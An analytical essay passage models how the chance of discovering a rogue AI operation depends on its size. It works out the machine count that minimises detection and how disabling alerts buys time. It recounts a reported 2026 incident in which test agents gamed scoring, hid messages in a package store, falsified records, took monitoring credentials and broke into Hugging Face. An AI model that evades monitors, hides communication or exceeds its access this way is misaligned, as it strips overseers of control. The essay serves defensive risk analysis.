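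The commenters largely agreed that a rogue operation would stay small compared with legitimate developers, but disagreed about whether anyone could get rid of it completely. The takeover claim depends more on the operation's size than on its survival. Even so, 5% of the world's chips is a high bar. If the world has 15 million H100-equivalents, 5% is 750,000, over 60 times what the 20-hour training run needs. An operation far too small to compete with a leading developer could still be large enough to shorten a particular step. Nobody in the exchange estimated how quickly the risk of discovery grows with size.

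### A toy model of exposure

Take the earlier job with 10,000 machine-hours of scoring that divides freely and 20 hours of refinement that does not. On *n* machines it lasts 20 + 10,000/*n* hours. If the AI keeps all *n* machines until the end, its exposure in machine-hours is

*n* × (20 + 10,000/*n*) = 20*n* + 10,000.

The scoring adds 10,000 machine-hours to the exposure no matter how many machines share the work. The refinement adds 20*n* machine-hours, where *n* is the number of machines, because all but one of them sit idle until it finishes.

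If each machine-hour carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of discovery, the chance that somebody notices over *E* machine-hours is 1 − 0.999999ᴱ. This rate is invented, as are those in the table's other columns, which use different assumptions.

| Machines | Duration (hours) | AI keeps every machine | AI releases idle machines | Same, plus a risk for each machine acquired | Only a steady risk per hour |
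|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,020 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 120 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 21 | 19% | 1.0% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.01 | Nearly 100% | 1.0% | Nearly 100% | 2.0% |

If the AI keeps every machine, going from 100 machines to 10,000 raises the risk of discovery from 1.2% to 19%. Going to a million makes discovery almost certain and saves less than an hour.

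An AI that gives up its idle machines when the refinement starts has the same exposure, 10,020 machine-hours, however many machines it used, so the extra speed adds no risk. This is the best case for the takeover claim. Giving up the machines is less realistic in a plan with many steps, because the AI would need them again soon and might not get them back in a shortage. Records of the AI's activity may also remain on a machine after the AI has left.

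Acquiring the machines can also be risky, since each one may involve a payment, an account or a break-in. The table assumes a one-in-100,000 chance of discovery for each machine acquired. With 10,000 machines, the total risk is 10% even if the AI releases them promptly, and 27% if it keeps them all.

The last column assumes that the hourly chance of discovery doesn't depend on the operation's size. For example, somebody may already be investigating the AI for another reason and have a 0.1% chance of finding it in any given hour. A larger operation is then safer because it finishes sooner.

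Both kinds of risk probably exist. If *h* is the risk per hour and *m* the risk per machine-hour, and both are small, an AI that keeps its machines faces a total risk of roughly

*h* × (20 + 10,000/*n*) + *m* × (20*n* + 10,000).

The chance of discovery is lowest when *n* = √(500*h*/*m*). With the two rates used above, that is about 700 machines, which finish the job in 34 hours with just under a 6% chance of discovery. If monitoring became ten times better at spotting individual machines, the least risky number of machines would fall to about 220, the job would take 65 hours and the risk would be 19%. Monitoring can therefore slow down a cautious AI without catching it.

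### When discoveries are connected

Discoveries often have a common cause, whereas the model treats each machine-hour as an independent chance of discovery. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the watchers' tools cannot recognise what the AI is doing on any machine. The risk of discovery then cannot exceed 5%, even with a million machines. If the tools can recognise it, a large operation will almost certainly be found. Under these assumptions, adding machines beyond a certain number barely changes the risk.

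Connections between machines also affect how much the AI loses. If 10,000 machines are split into ten groups of 1,000, each group has about a 2% chance of being discovered during the 21-hour job, and the chance that somebody finds at least one group is still 19%. When a group is found and nothing links it to the others, the AI will usually lose only that group. If a shared account or the same unusual program leads investigators to the rest, it loses all ten.

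The argument that a divided operation could survive therefore depends on its parts having little in common. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and groups working on the same job have to exchange results. A training run needs all its machines to stay in contact, while scoring separate designs needs very little contact and so is easier to split up and hide. Scoring also speeds up the most with extra machines.

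In 2018, Proofpoint counted more than half a million infected computers in a mining network where discovery on one machine didn't spread to the rest. If the network averaged half that size over eight months, it accumulated about 1.5 billion machine-hours. At one discovery per million machine-hours, there would have been about 1,500 discoveries. Many owners probably noticed their computers slowing down, but cleaning one computer doesn't shut down a network.

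### The exposure of discarded branches

Guessing ahead raises the chance of being noticed even when it works. Suppose each step of a plan uses 100 machines for 20 hours and has ten possible results. Running three steps in order takes 60 hours and 6,000 machine-hours. To finish all three in 20 hours, the AI has to run the second step for each of the ten possible results of the first, and the third step for each of the hundred combinations. That takes 11,100 machines and 222,000 machine-hours, and the AI will discard the results of 216,000 of those hours. If each machine-hour carries a one-in-a-million chance of being noticed, the total chance rises from 0.6% to 20%.

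A branch that stays on the AI's own machines adds only machine-hours. If a branch involves an attempt on somebody else's system, a failed attempt may leave a record there that the AI can't discard.

### Being noticed and being stopped

Somebody who notices an operation still has to work out what it is, decide to act and have the means to shut it down. Suppose this takes a fixed time, and the AI succeeds if its job finishes first. Using the model in which the AI keeps every machine, these are the chances that somebody stops the job before it ends:

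| Time from notice to shutdown | 100 machines, 120 hours | 10,000 machines, 21 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 19% |
| 1 hour | 1.2% | 18% |
| 12 hours | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| 24 hours | 1.0% | 0% |

If defenders take 24 hours to respond, even an alarm in the first minute comes too late to stop the larger operation. Its size is therefore no handicap in this case, although it would be a serious one against defenders who respond within an hour. Finishing one job does not complete a plan, and people who notice it late can still interfere with the next step.

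### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, shows how a large group of AI agents was noticed and stopped. It began with a test at OpenAI called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did, based on six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both organisations that study AI safety.

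OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had together sent over a thousand messages.

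By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work of finding a general way to cheat, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time.

About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the solutions, as it wrote in its later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Once the attack was under way on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined it. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having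 administrator-level control over several groups of machines.

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Nearly half took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The agents could tolerate many failures because they could quickly try something else, but the failures also added to the record that investigators later used.

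### Who noticed what, and when

The agents had been exchanging messages and evading restrictions for two months before the attack. The table combines OpenAI's technical report on the incident with the Hugging Face dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Began leaving notes for one another during training, and reached the internet | Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and saw forbidden internet access |
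| 26 and 27 June | Took control of the package store | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4 and 5 July | Overloaded the package store, which failed | Responders discovered the takeover and took the store offline |
| 7 and 8 July | Found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet | OpenAI had resumed its tests on 7 July |
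| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team cut off network access on 13 July |
| 16 and 17 July | Continued to work inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began to investigate |
| 20 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the test down | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident |

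OpenAI's staff had therefore noticed some of the agents' behaviour three times before the attack on Hugging Face. The June alert came a day after the agents took control of the package store, but it was about their scanning of the internal network. Responders found the takeover only on 5 July, nine days after it began, and took the store offline later that day. Those who responded to the June alert knew that the agents were using the store as a message board. But according to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or how much the messages mattered.

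The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eleven days after the new message board appeared on 8 July. OpenAI took another day to connect the agents with the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

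Hugging Face was faster. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, which is still long enough for three consecutive 20-hour steps.

Accounts differ on what went wrong at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack by connecting several signals. According to noze, the company's later report said that its security tools produced signals during the attack, but that nothing connected them or gave them the right priority. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the tools connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. In all three accounts, the tools recorded signs of the attack before a person acted on them.

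The date of the response is also slightly uncertain. TechTrenches puts containment on 16 July, but that may be the date of the announcement instead, since the last recorded action was on 13 July. According to the announcement, Hugging Face had detected the attack "earlier this week" and the agents had spread over a weekend. This fits 13 July, which was a Monday.

No outsider has confirmed the dates of OpenAI's internal alerts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a longer official period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.

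### Did their numbers give the agents away?

The failure of the package store in July is good evidence for the sceptic in the forum exchange. The agents' constant activity overloaded the store, and the failure led responders to a takeover they had missed a week earlier. A smaller group of agents might have kept control for longer.

The second message board is evidence against the idea that a larger footprint raises the chance of being noticed. By 20 July, the part of the store where the agents exchanged messages held about 20 million files and directories, nearly all of them related to cheating. But according to OpenAI, the alert on 19 July came from unusual use of internal accounts, not from the amount of activity. At Hugging Face, the agents' busiest day was 11 July, when they averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. The security team cut them off two days later.

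These figures also show that the assumption of independent discoveries can be badly wrong. noze counts 11,569 recorded actions on 11 and 12 July. If each had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a person respond, the chance that nobody responded would have been about one in 100,000. (Some of the actions took place outside Hugging Face's systems, so the true chance would be somewhat higher.) More likely, one weakness in how alerts reached people let thousands of actions through. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, adds that each of the agents' early probes was too minor to require escalation.

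The 1,200 agents also stood out less because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on its own machines, so they were a small part of the normal traffic. They didn't have to acquire the hardware, which removes one of the risks in the toy model. An AI that rented or hijacked as many machines elsewhere might stand out much more.

The case also doesn't show how long an AI could stay hidden if it tried. Many agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. An AI trying to avoid human attention might leave fewer traces. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and reports that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Better-defended systems might therefore have caught the agents sooner.

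A large volume of activity can also slow the response, because defenders have to analyze it. The agents left more than 17,000 events to examine, which SANS notes were full of the agents' own commentary and test code that looked like malicious software. Hugging Face used its own AI agents and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. The work of reading thousands of log entries is easy to split among machines, so defenders can benefit from parallel compute too. But several commercial models refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face first had to set up a different model on its own hardware.

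### How quickly could people stop it next time?

After OpenAI connected the agents with the attack, most of the shutdown took days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. It then found one more version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July.

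What an operation leaves behind can also help other agents. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain control. Taking the store offline two weeks earlier had stopped the agents for only a few days. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found new ways around the restrictions.

Both companies have tried to shorten the delay between an alert and a response. Hugging Face says that a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves the problem. If these systems work, they would move the defenders from the bottom of the shutdown table to near the top, where a large footprint is a disadvantage. But they depend on the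 monitoring raising an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An AI that used such access to disable the alerts would have more time, however quickly staff normally respond.

### The cases nobody has found

Other incidents might show whether larger operations are usually found sooner. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing. But a count of incidents doesn't include the size of each operation or how long people took to notice it, and a comparison would need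 both. According to Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR also found that year that AI models could start small unauthorised deployments at all four companies it studied, and its tester at one of them expected discovery within days or at most weeks.

Even a complete list of known incidents would leave out the operations that nobody discovered, which can make detection look much better than it is. Suppose that many operations each last ten days, and that people have a 1% chance of noticing any one of them on each day. They will find fewer than one in ten, after about five days on average. Somebody who studied only those cases might conclude that people usually find such operations within days.

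The missing cases also distort comparisons by size. If small operations are harder to notice, the record will contain too few of them, and the small ones it does contain may have been unusually careless. Even the Hugging Face record has gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained actions the agents had falsified. All the falsified actions they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out having missed others.
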